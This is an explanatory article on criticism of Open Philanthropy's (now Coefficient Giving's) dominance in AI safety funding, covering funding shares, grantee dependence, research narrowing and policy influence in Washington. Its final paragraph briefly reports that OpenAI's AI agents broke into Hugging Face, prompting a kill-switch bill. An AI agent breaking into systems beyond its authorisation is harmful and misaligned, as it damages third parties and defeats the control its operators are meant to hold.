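# Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence over AI safety and AI policy

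## How much of AI safety's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, and is the share falling?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants and advises donors. Since 2015 it has funded AI safety, which here means research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. It gives the field more than any other charitable funder. Critics say that a funder of this size narrows what researchers study, makes grantees dependent on it, buys influence over AI policy in Washington and is too close to the AI company Anthropic. Most of these criticisms are more serious if it provides a larger share of the field's money.

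Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell's staff met Tuna and Moskovitz in 2011, as Karnofsky recounted in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012). The couple had just started a foundation, Good Ventures, and meant to give away most of their wealth. They backed a joint project with GiveWell instead of hiring staff for the foundation. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

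Good Ventures still has no employees, Tuna said in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, which are then paid by several legal entities, including the Good Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures can decline a recommendation and sometimes does. The couple also sit on the board that oversees the grantmaking staff. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair, with Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, as the other members. Tuna says she was slower than her colleagues to see AI as urgent, and that she trusted their judgement.

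According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark a plan to serve many donors, and turned its internal programmes into funds that outside donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### Money, choice and dependence

AI safety funding can be concentrated in several ways. One fortune may supply most of the money. One team may choose most of the grants, whoever owns the money. Or a grantee (an organisation or person that receives a grant) may get most of its budget from one funder and face closure without it.

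The source of the money can change without changing who selects the grants, and vice versa. In 2026 Moskovitz put $29 million into a grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose only funder until then was the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Twelve part-time recommenders worked on that round, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. The money came from the same fortune that funds Coefficient Giving, but the grants went through a separate selection process. When a new donor takes Coefficient Giving's advice, the same people choose the grants with money from a new source.

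### The share in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a charitable funding platform and one of the smaller funders, lists thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. Its figures add up to the following totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
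| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly seven times as much as the next largest funder, Longview, a donor-advising group. In the forecast for 2026, Coefficient Giving's spending rises about 2.4-fold, but all other funders' combined giving rises more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million, so Coefficient Giving's share falls.

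How far Coefficient Giving's share falls in 2026 depends on forecasts that have already changed. More than a third of the growth outside Coefficient Giving comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation said it was finalising AI grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Without its $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share is 62%. For Longview, the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled a half-year figure to reach roughly $350 million. Using that figure instead of $200 million makes Coefficient Giving's share 50%. A fair estimate is between a half and three-fifths.

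Coefficient Giving's own $1 billion figure also needs checking, because its leaders seemed to disagree about it. In March 2026, Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might put their time into starting new organisations that could absorb large sums later. Two months later, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone, plus money from other advised donors. Manifund adopted his $1 billion figure.

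Muehlhauser's forecast has held up better. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. August alone accounted for $352 million. Funding for technical safety research had already grown faster than the total, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

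The $1 billion is a commitment, and some of it may be spent after 2026. The 2026 total includes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. If the $1 billion includes the full value of such grants in the year they are approved, it overstates what Coefficient Giving will pay out in 2026, and so its share of that year's spending.

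The 2025 figure has the opposite weakness, because Manifund built it from public grant records, which have gaps. By November the two relevant databases showed about $287 million for 2026, less than the reported total for August alone. On the other hand, $85 million of the $409 million comes from a fund that also supports effective altruism (the movement to do the most good per dollar or hour) and work on other catastrophic risks. The 2025 share stays near 70% either way, at 67% without that fund and 69% using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million.

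The total funding for AI safety is less certain. Manifund's total leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It also counts some money twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds a group that makes its own grants. Open Philanthropy's own estimate was larger. In 2025 it put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion a year, which it said was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Open Philanthropy's $168 million for 2024 would be between 22% and 37%. The two estimates must define the field differently, so they cannot show a trend from 2024 to 2025. The 70% is best read as a share of giving by specialist AI safety funders.

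The decisions about where the money goes are also made by a small number of people. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. To speed up grantmaking, Coefficient Giving now asks only one person besides the lead investigator to actively sign off on a typical grant. As a result, one or two people's view of a research agenda can determine whether it gets tens of millions of dollars.

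Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. If every grantee kept Coefficient Giving below half of its budget, Coefficient Giving could give no more than all other funders combined. Those funders gave $157 million in 2025, according to Manifund's list, while Coefficient Giving gave $409 million. Unless grantees had a lot of other income, many of them must have missed the target. The gap is much narrower in the 2026 forecasts. Muehlhauser, speaking from inside Coefficient Giving, also says that some good groups have funding gaps because they are trying to diversify, and money from other funders is scarcer.

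### Attempts to bring in other funders

In 2023, Open Philanthropy tried to build up EA Funds, which regrants donations from effective altruists, as an independent funder. The two were then closely tied. The chairs of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and Infrastructure Fund also worked at Open Philanthropy, and their supervisor there sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity. Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' whole operations budget. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) set out a plan for both chairs to step down and for Open Philanthropy to replace its fixed grant with a match. Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 from the public, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. The match excluded very large donors, since their money might leave the funds dependent on a few big givers again.

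One stated aim was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds described fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than its own evaluator thought necessary. If that is typical, people defer to a dominant funder even when it doesn't ask them to, and the funder's goodwill does not fix the problem.

A later note on the *EA Funds organisational update* says donors had filled the Long-Term Future Fund's match by 21 December 2023. No sizeable rival to Open Philanthropy followed. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $1.2 million in 2025, or 0.2% of Manifund's total, and announced its closure in August 2026. Its successor expects to give $4 million this year. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) still says that early-stage work "needs many more funders, evaluators, and organizations".

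By October 2025 Open Philanthropy was making the case against its own dominance in public. It wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and that others could correct its blind spots. It gave four reasons for wanting more donors:

- Good Ventures passes over some grants that the staff think outstanding, such as grants to certain conservative policy groups.
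- Policy groups gain from donors who fit their setting. A right-of-centre group does better with visibly right-of-centre money, and a European one with European money.
- Other funders make different bets. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was slow to see how much AI progress had raised the value of technical safety work, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been active there.
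- The field as a whole has too little money for the size of the risk.

From these it concluded that it could usually point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning those that only just clear its bar. Coefficient Giving's staff pick the grants in both cases, so the multiple measures the value of having the money come from someone else, not better choices by outsiders. Part of that value comes from matching. When a grantee caps Good Ventures at half its budget, each new outside dollar lets Good Ventures add about one more, and Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. The post was an invitation to donors and showed no calculation behind the range, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. It matters more that the funder itself sees a real drawback in relying on one source of money.

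Money from other donors has grown since. Open Philanthropy directed over $100 million of it in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of everything it directed that year. Those sums cover all causes, including malaria and lead poisoning. The best evidence on AI's share is The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), an Associated Press interview. It reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, "mostly toward global health causes", which leaves less than half for AI and all other causes combined.

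The number of AI donors is rising faster than the published sums. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy was advising over 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety. In May 2026, Muehlhauser spoke of dozens of funders, some with billions to give. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a large increase in philanthropy, partly from people who grew rich at Anthropic. Little of this new money had reached grantees by the summer. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

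### Two funders, or one twice as large?

In July 2026 effective altruists were debating whether donors should want Coefficient Giving to double in size or a second, independent organization like it to exist.

The main argument for a second large funder is that it could support good projects the first one wrongly rejects. Without another funder large enough to step in, one grantmaker's misjudgment can end a good project. Suppose, for illustration, that each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects and that their errors are independent. Both would then reject only 16% of good projects (0.4 × 0.4). Doubling the first funder's budget would not help the projects it had misjudged. A second funder would also protect the field against scandal or collapse at the first. Grantees of the FTX Foundation faced this risk in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed.

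The same arithmetic supports an objection that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project gets funded if even the most optimistic of them backs it. If each funder wrongly backs 10% of harmful projects, adding a second raises the share that get funded from 10% to 19%. That is a serious problem in a field where a bad project might speed up the dangers it was meant to reduce. It is a reason to have a few careful funders rather than hundreds, but it does not show that one is best. A lone funder also makes contested decisions. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a commenter under Muehlhauser's post wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Funders can also share opinions without merging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding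 opinions on disputed grants.

A better reply is that experienced grantmakers are scarce. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and Muehlhauser reports that it routinely finishes hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than planned. A second large funder would probably recruit from the first. In the short run, the field would then gain little extra time for evaluating grants, and colleagues who learned the work together would tend to make the same mistakes, so the drop from 40% to 16% would mostly disappear. A commenter who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that the shortage is so severe, since that fund brings in part-timers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that they respond to applications, whereas much of his team's work is to identify missing organisations and find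 founders for them, which takes far longer. They can both be right, because part-timers can give independent second opinions on existing projects now, while a full rival to Coefficient Giving would take years to staff.

Donors who give from Open Philanthropy's list of recommendations do not help projects that its staff have wrongly left off. Gertler (2025), writing for the staff in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, said that new partners may favour some funds over others, but that the organisation's approach to selecting causes would not change. These donors can still support a conservative think tank that Good Ventures would turn down, and can help a grantee reduce Good Ventures' share of its budget to below half.

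## Does relying on one funder narrow what researchers study and say?

A dominant funder can narrow a field without giving anyone an order. The process would have four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A few grantmakers favour the kinds of work they know and believe in. A breakdown of grants by subject would show this, ideally set against the good proposals they turned down.
2. Applicants guess at those tastes and write proposals to match. The best evidence would be researchers who changed their plans for this reason.
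3. Rejected projects close, and their staff move to work that pays. This matters most where other competent judges thought the project was good.
4. Grantees stop criticising the funder in public. Silence leaves few records, so the evidence has to come from private accounts or anonymous surveys.

If reliance on one funder narrows research for years, most people left in the field share the same assumptions and methods, and nobody corrects the resulting errors. Critics call this an intellectual monoculture. Much of the evidence comes from online arguments among a few well-informed people, several of whom had money at stake. It is fairly good evidence of what the funder did, but poor evidence of how many researchers changed course as a result.

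### The 2024 exits

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and, by default, to enter no new ones in the near term. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better.

The announcement did not list the areas. Forum users named the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, some gene editing, and "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might have morally significant experiences. Most of these areas are outside AI safety. Replying to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities reported losing support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. It estimated that it had also lost significant money for work on digital minds. Another foundation agreed to sustain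 the group's insect work through 2026.

The exits involved at most about $30 million of the roughly $600 million Good Ventures was giving each year. They matter more as evidence of who decides what gets funded. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, and Berger asked other funders to get in touch about it. He called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk.

Moskovitz explained in the comments that every controversial grant used up some of his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. He had first tried to screen out individual grants that he would regret, but could not predict them well enough, so he cut more broadly. He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough.

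A donor is entitled to do all of this, but it meant that one couple's limited patience could cut off funding for grantees in an area that professional grantmakers thought promising. Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds in October 2025, but a small research group may not survive a gap that long.

### Habryka's criticism

The most persistent critic of these changes is Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. This forum is the main meeting place of the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that produced much of the early writing on AI risk. Habryka has a stake in the dispute because Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support.

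*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarizes a podcast interview in which Habryka argues that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka says a project had to be *obviously* low-risk, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response.

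If Habryka is right about the lack of contact, researchers end up avoiding far more than the donor meant to exclude. Staff who cannot ask the donor will avoid some grants he would have accepted, and applicants who cannot ask the staff will avoid some projects the staff would have recommended.

Habryka also says that a group that did any work in an excluded area could lose funding for everything else it did, unless that work was a very small part of the whole. He says several Open Philanthropy staff confirmed this to him, and Moskovitz's account of the cuts is broadly consistent with it. Such a rule deters researchers more than a refusal to fund a topic does, because they can often find a little money elsewhere for a side project, but few would start one that put their main budget at risk.

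Moskovitz objected that readers attributed everything to public relations and ignored his other reasons. But when Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's own staff felt, Moskovitz accepted the description and concluded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. This is the strongest evidence for the charge because it comes from the donor himself, although it concerns the funder's staff more directly than its grantees.

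Open Philanthropy has not shut out AI safety's early figures as a class, contrary to Habryka's broadest claim. In 2024 he wrote that he could think of no one who had shaped AI safety or rationalism and could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. He soon added exceptions, and another researcher pointed out that many early figures, including Geoffrey Irving, had jobs at AI companies or in government and needed no grants. Habryka also guessed, very tentatively, that Redwood Research could no longer get funding, but Coefficient Giving's grantmakers backed both Redwood and Irving's new organisation with large sums in 2026. His criticism is much more accurate for a smaller group of rationalist organisations, such as Lightcone and the educational programmes SPARC and ESPR.

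### Right-of-centre groups

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz is a large donor to the Democratic Party. In the discussion under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one commenter replied "This is false" without giving evidence. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, for work on immigration. In 2021 it had also supported a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference.

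Those grants show that Open Philanthropy has funded groups on the right. But they went to causes other than AI, and the 2021 grant came at least two years before the change Habryka describes, so they do not settle the dispute over AI.

After the November 2024 election, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders he advised, and that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He also wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects "to several funders". When a reader asked why that sentence did not mention Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said that the boundaries were fuzzy and very different from how Habryka had described them.

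Good Ventures may well be more flexible than most donors and still shape the field more by what it won't fund, because it gives so much more money. The other donors Muehlhauser advised declined most of his team's recommendations, though he says that together they often funded the target groups.

Muehlhauser also argued that conservative AI policy work lacked good proposals more than money. He said millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had turned up only a few projects good enough to recommend. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. The shortage of applicants does not show which explanation is right, since people who expect a refusal may never start an organisation.

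In October 2025 Good Ventures said it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. The next day Coefficient Giving published a post, under its old name, that still cited certain conservative policy groups as an example of what Good Ventures does not fund. The evidence therefore suggests that Good Ventures excluded some right-of-centre AI policy work but not all of it, and that it has since loosened this restriction.

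### Guessing at the funder's tastes

Muehlhauser warned people not to read much into a rejection. He wrote that his team declined most proposals for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about those reasons were wrong. He meant this as a defence, but it also confirms that people were guessing. Moskovitz had chosen to explain less because details gave critics more to attack.

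Open Philanthropy rejected a funding application from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 for lack of money. The group's director published the rejection email, in which Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes" and concluded that it did not clear an especially high bar for advocacy organisations. The email contained no scores and no explanation of where the bar was. Open Philanthropy does publish criteria for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but it weighs them "holistically".

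Four other funders also turned the group down, so one funder's preferences alone do not explain its closure. But the funders may not have reached their judgements fully independently. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the group that they were mainly deferring to what people in Washington had said.

The director wanted funders to publish scoring rubrics, like those he had used when running grant rounds for homelessness services. He also thought that grantmakers with research backgrounds were biased towards research. By his count, AI safety grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. Rubrics would leave applicants guessing less and might expose that bias. But they might not make the field more varied, because applicants who know what earns points will design their projects to fit the rubric.

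### What the technical grants went to

The claim that relying on one funder narrows research is easiest to test on technical work, where some of the grants are public. In autumn 2024, a LessWrong user searched Open Philanthropy's database and found $28 million in technical AI safety grants for that year. Of this, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Funding for all other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The user worried that the money would show people clearly that dangerous AI was arriving but would do nothing to prevent it.

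The count was rough. The user classified most grants by title alone, and an Open Philanthropy employee replied that the database was missing some grants already approved, with two months of the year still to go. Coefficient Giving later put the 2024 total at $46 million. If the two totals cover the same kinds of grants, the missing $18 million sets limits on the true share:

| Assumption about the missing $18M | Evaluations and benchmarks, of $46M | Share |
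|---|---|---|
| None went to evaluations | $19M | 41% |
| The same share as the rest | $31M | 68% |
| All went to evaluations | $37M | 80% |

Even the lowest figure is high for one type of research, because many of the grants came from an open call for exactly that kind of work. The employee defended the choice, arguing that clear measurements of what AI can do may persuade people to pay for safeguards. The count left out a lot of technical safety training and recruitment, which Open Philanthropy paid for from a separate budget.

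The fall in other technical work needs a different explanation. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, blamed a shortage of grantmakers, caused partly by difficulty hiring them. He was replying to a critic who thought the funder had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for the subject. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

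The events of 2025 support him on staffing. Favaloro built a new team, and Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals, with about $40 million to spend over five months. Technical funding more than tripled that year, across more than 200 grants. His point about a lack of projects looks weaker in hindsight, because so many appeared once a team was looking for them. Berger's partial defence, in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter, is that better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable. Some of the projects funded in 2025 might not have been possible a year earlier.

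Two hundred grants could still all support versions of the same idea, and Berger's letter doesn't break them down by subject. The call influenced what people proposed by listing the research areas that Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers thought most useful. But Open Philanthropy also welcomed people new to those areas, and requests ranging from small computing costs to the launch of a new organisation.

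Some critics say that the missing subject is theory, meaning mathematical and philosophical work on how to align AI systems much more capable than today's. They argue that would-be theorists take experimental jobs because those are the jobs that exist. A boom in experimental research would not address that complaint and might make the problem worse. But the evidence for the complaint is anecdotal, and a funder can reasonably believe that researchers now learn more from experiments than from theory. The 2024 figures show a heavy concentration on one method, but without a similar count for 2025 or 2026, nobody can say whether it lasted.

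### Shared assumptions

Researchers can use many methods and still share the premise that catastrophic risk from AI deserves priority. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) states that the "vast majority" of the AI work it funds is aimed at catastrophic risk. A funder is entitled to choose that purpose, but it becomes a problem when the same funder supplies most of the money for studying whether the premise is right.

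Muehlhauser replies that his organisation has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. Its strategy has also been less settled than critics suggest. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* cites a 2020 post in which Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter regulation would reduce or increase catastrophic risk. Berger says that the organisation still has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and therefore funds a range of approaches.

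Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the harsher argument that AI safety money circulates within an insular community built around the tech industry. It notes that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in recorded 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risks, against about $150 million for global health. Those totals show which causes the funder prefers, but showing that the money circulates among insiders would require tracing who received it and how many recipients were new.

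According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications, so an outsider first has to come to a grantmaker's attention. The 2025 call was an important exception. Berger seems aware of the danger. In his letter he warns against "thinking we have all the answers" and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". But he also wants his staff to take responsibility for whole problems and help create missing organisations. He admits that these aims are in tension and leaves each team to balance them.

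### Do grantees keep quiet?

Muehlhauser says that several grantees regularly criticise leading AI companies, and that he would like to see more of it. A colleague collected examples, and Muehlhauser corrected the list after readers noticed that some came from writers at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples suggest that grantees don't generally stay silent about AI companies, but they are little evidence of whether grantees feel free to criticise their funder. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics. His "honest best guess" was that Good Ventures was less tolerant, especially of criticism aimed at Moskovitz, but he gave no example of a grantee who lost funding over such criticism.

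Another critic, more comfortable than Habryka with political caution, described milder pressure. This critic said that people close to Open Philanthropy felt they should check with others before speaking out, and that they were blamed more for acting than for doing nothing. The deference among EA Funds' managers fits this description.

One complaint shows how easily suspicion grows and how careful people are about voicing it. In 2024 a forum user wrote that Open Philanthropy had promised a project a grant, then cut it by the exact amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered. The user later withdrew the accusation and apologised. The other fund's $200,000 had come first, and Open Philanthropy had taken it into account before confirming its own grant, so it had broken no promise.

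Even with that correction, the project ended up with no more than Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given it, because Open Philanthropy agreed to cover the project's smaller budget minus the $200,000. In effect, the other fund's money freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy's priorities. When a dominant funder adjusts its grants like this, a second funder adds less variety than its spending suggests. Such adjustments aren't always unfair. The AI researcher Neel Nanda had a grant reduced in the same way and thought it "extremely reasonable", since he had no use for more money.

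The user also kept the project's name secret, partly to protect its chances of getting money from Open Philanthropy. The person who supplied the correction asked to stay anonymous too, even though the correction cleared the funder of breaking a promise. Their caution shows that people close to Open Philanthropy's funding saw a risk in speaking openly, though it doesn't prove that the funder punishes critics.

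Some groups protect their independence by not taking Open Philanthropy's money. Habryka says that the Alignment Research Center and METR, which tests advanced AI models, mostly avoided its grants because of conflicts of interest. He says they then took a large share of other donors' money, which left less for groups that Open Philanthropy had rejected.

### Money for journalism

Reporters could raise criticisms that grantees keep to themselves, but some reporters depend on the same funder. Transformer, a publication about AI and AI policy, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. More charitable money for AI journalism is coming. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, had pledged to spend $10 million on mainstream and independent coverage of AI by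 the end of 2027.

Disclosure lets readers judge a published story with the funding in mind, but it doesn't show them which stories an editor decided not to pursue. The risk also depends on the subject. Transformer has no obvious financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, but it does have one to go easy on Coefficient Giving and the think tanks it supports. A fair test would compare how funded and unfunded outlets cover those organisations, and which outlets are first to report unflattering stories about them.

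## What influence did its money have on AI policy in Washington?

Most of the public argument about Open Philanthropy's influence on government goes back to a Politico article of 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In it, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given tens of millions of dollars directly to think tanks that advise Washington on AI. Congress was then considering major AI laws, and critics feared that one funder's priorities would shape them.

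### The Horizon fellows

The salaries went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022", in Bordelon's words. Horizon recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields, trains them and helps them into policy jobs for up to two years. By October 2023, current and former Horizon fellows were working in:

- the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's top three lieutenants on AI legislation (Young's fellow worked on biosecurity)
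- the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime for AI, and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI
- the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both important in writing AI rules
- the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

The programme started with a much smaller presence in Congress. Open Philanthropy (2022) records a grant of $2,869,940 for a first cohort of 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to agencies and two to Congress. Less than two years later, Horizon fellows had reached at least six congressional offices and committees. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since that first grant.

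Bordelon cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries in both Congress and federal agencies. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to the Commerce Department in which Senator Ted Cruz described only the law's use in agencies. A nonprofit or university can lend an employee to an agency for a limited time and keep paying the employee's salary. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily count them.

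### Think tanks and a licensing proposal

Bordelon also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to three think tanks:

| Think tank | Grants |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55M before its 2019 launch, $42M in 2021 |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5M for AI risk in April 2023, $10M for biosecurity in May 2023 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Several for AI risk, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre |

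CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both RAND grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director and then a senior technology official in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy also recorded a $10.5 million gift to RAND under its AI programme, again for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Part of it went to a technology policy training programme. If that gift is separate from the biosecurity grant, the three RAND grants total $26 million.

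In April 2023, the month of RAND's first grant, RAND senior scientist Jeff Alstott was promoting licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to build or release the most advanced AI models. On 19 April, he emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet.

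RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the document was not yet final and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Alstott had written the proposal and shown it to dozens of staffers by the middle of the month, so he had probably started before the grant arrived, and the timing does not show that the grant produced it. But Matheny and Scharre also publicly supported licensing, so lawmakers heard the same recommendation from prominent people at two think tanks with the same funder.

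### Did catastrophic risk crowd out other harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that the focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, including bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might not deal with both because its attention to technology is so short that "we get one shot".

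Hiday answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasise present harms, and Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's policy grantees do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. RAND's later work gives Hiday some support, since in April 2024 it published a paper on how generative AI could spread misinformation, one of the harms on Raji's list.

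Venkatasubramanian's argument holds only if time spent on one kind of risk reduces the time spent on the other. Counts of hearings or bills on each subject, before and after the money arrived, would help to test that, but Bordelon's article has none. Raji's claim that her side was outgunned is better supported. In September 2023, civil rights and consumer groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on the harms of existing AI. They had no funder comparable to Open Philanthropy, which could give a single think tank $97 million. Its money clearly shifted the supply of experts towards catastrophic risk, but nobody has shown that a rule on bias or privacy failed as a result.

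### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Raji also argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the ones already ahead, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would put costs on those same companies, while start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems, would be exempt and so gain an advantage.

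Who is right depends on the threshold at which the rule applies. If a licence cost $50 million and were required only for models that cost more than $500 million to build, a small company spending $100 million would pay nothing, as Levine said. The licence would add 2.5% to the costs of a leading company spending $2 billion, but nearly 10% to those of a challenger just past the threshold. The government might also refuse the challenger a licence. Levine's reply therefore holds for small companies but not for the next serious rival to OpenAI.

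Not all the companies wanted this protection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The next year, IBM and Meta led a lobbying campaign against rules on advanced models, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, the campaign led key lawmakers to soften their language. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, was now unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it.

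Lieu changed course again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026). His record is only one case, but it fits a simple explanation, that company lobbying and alarming events both sway lawmakers regardless of what think tanks recommend.

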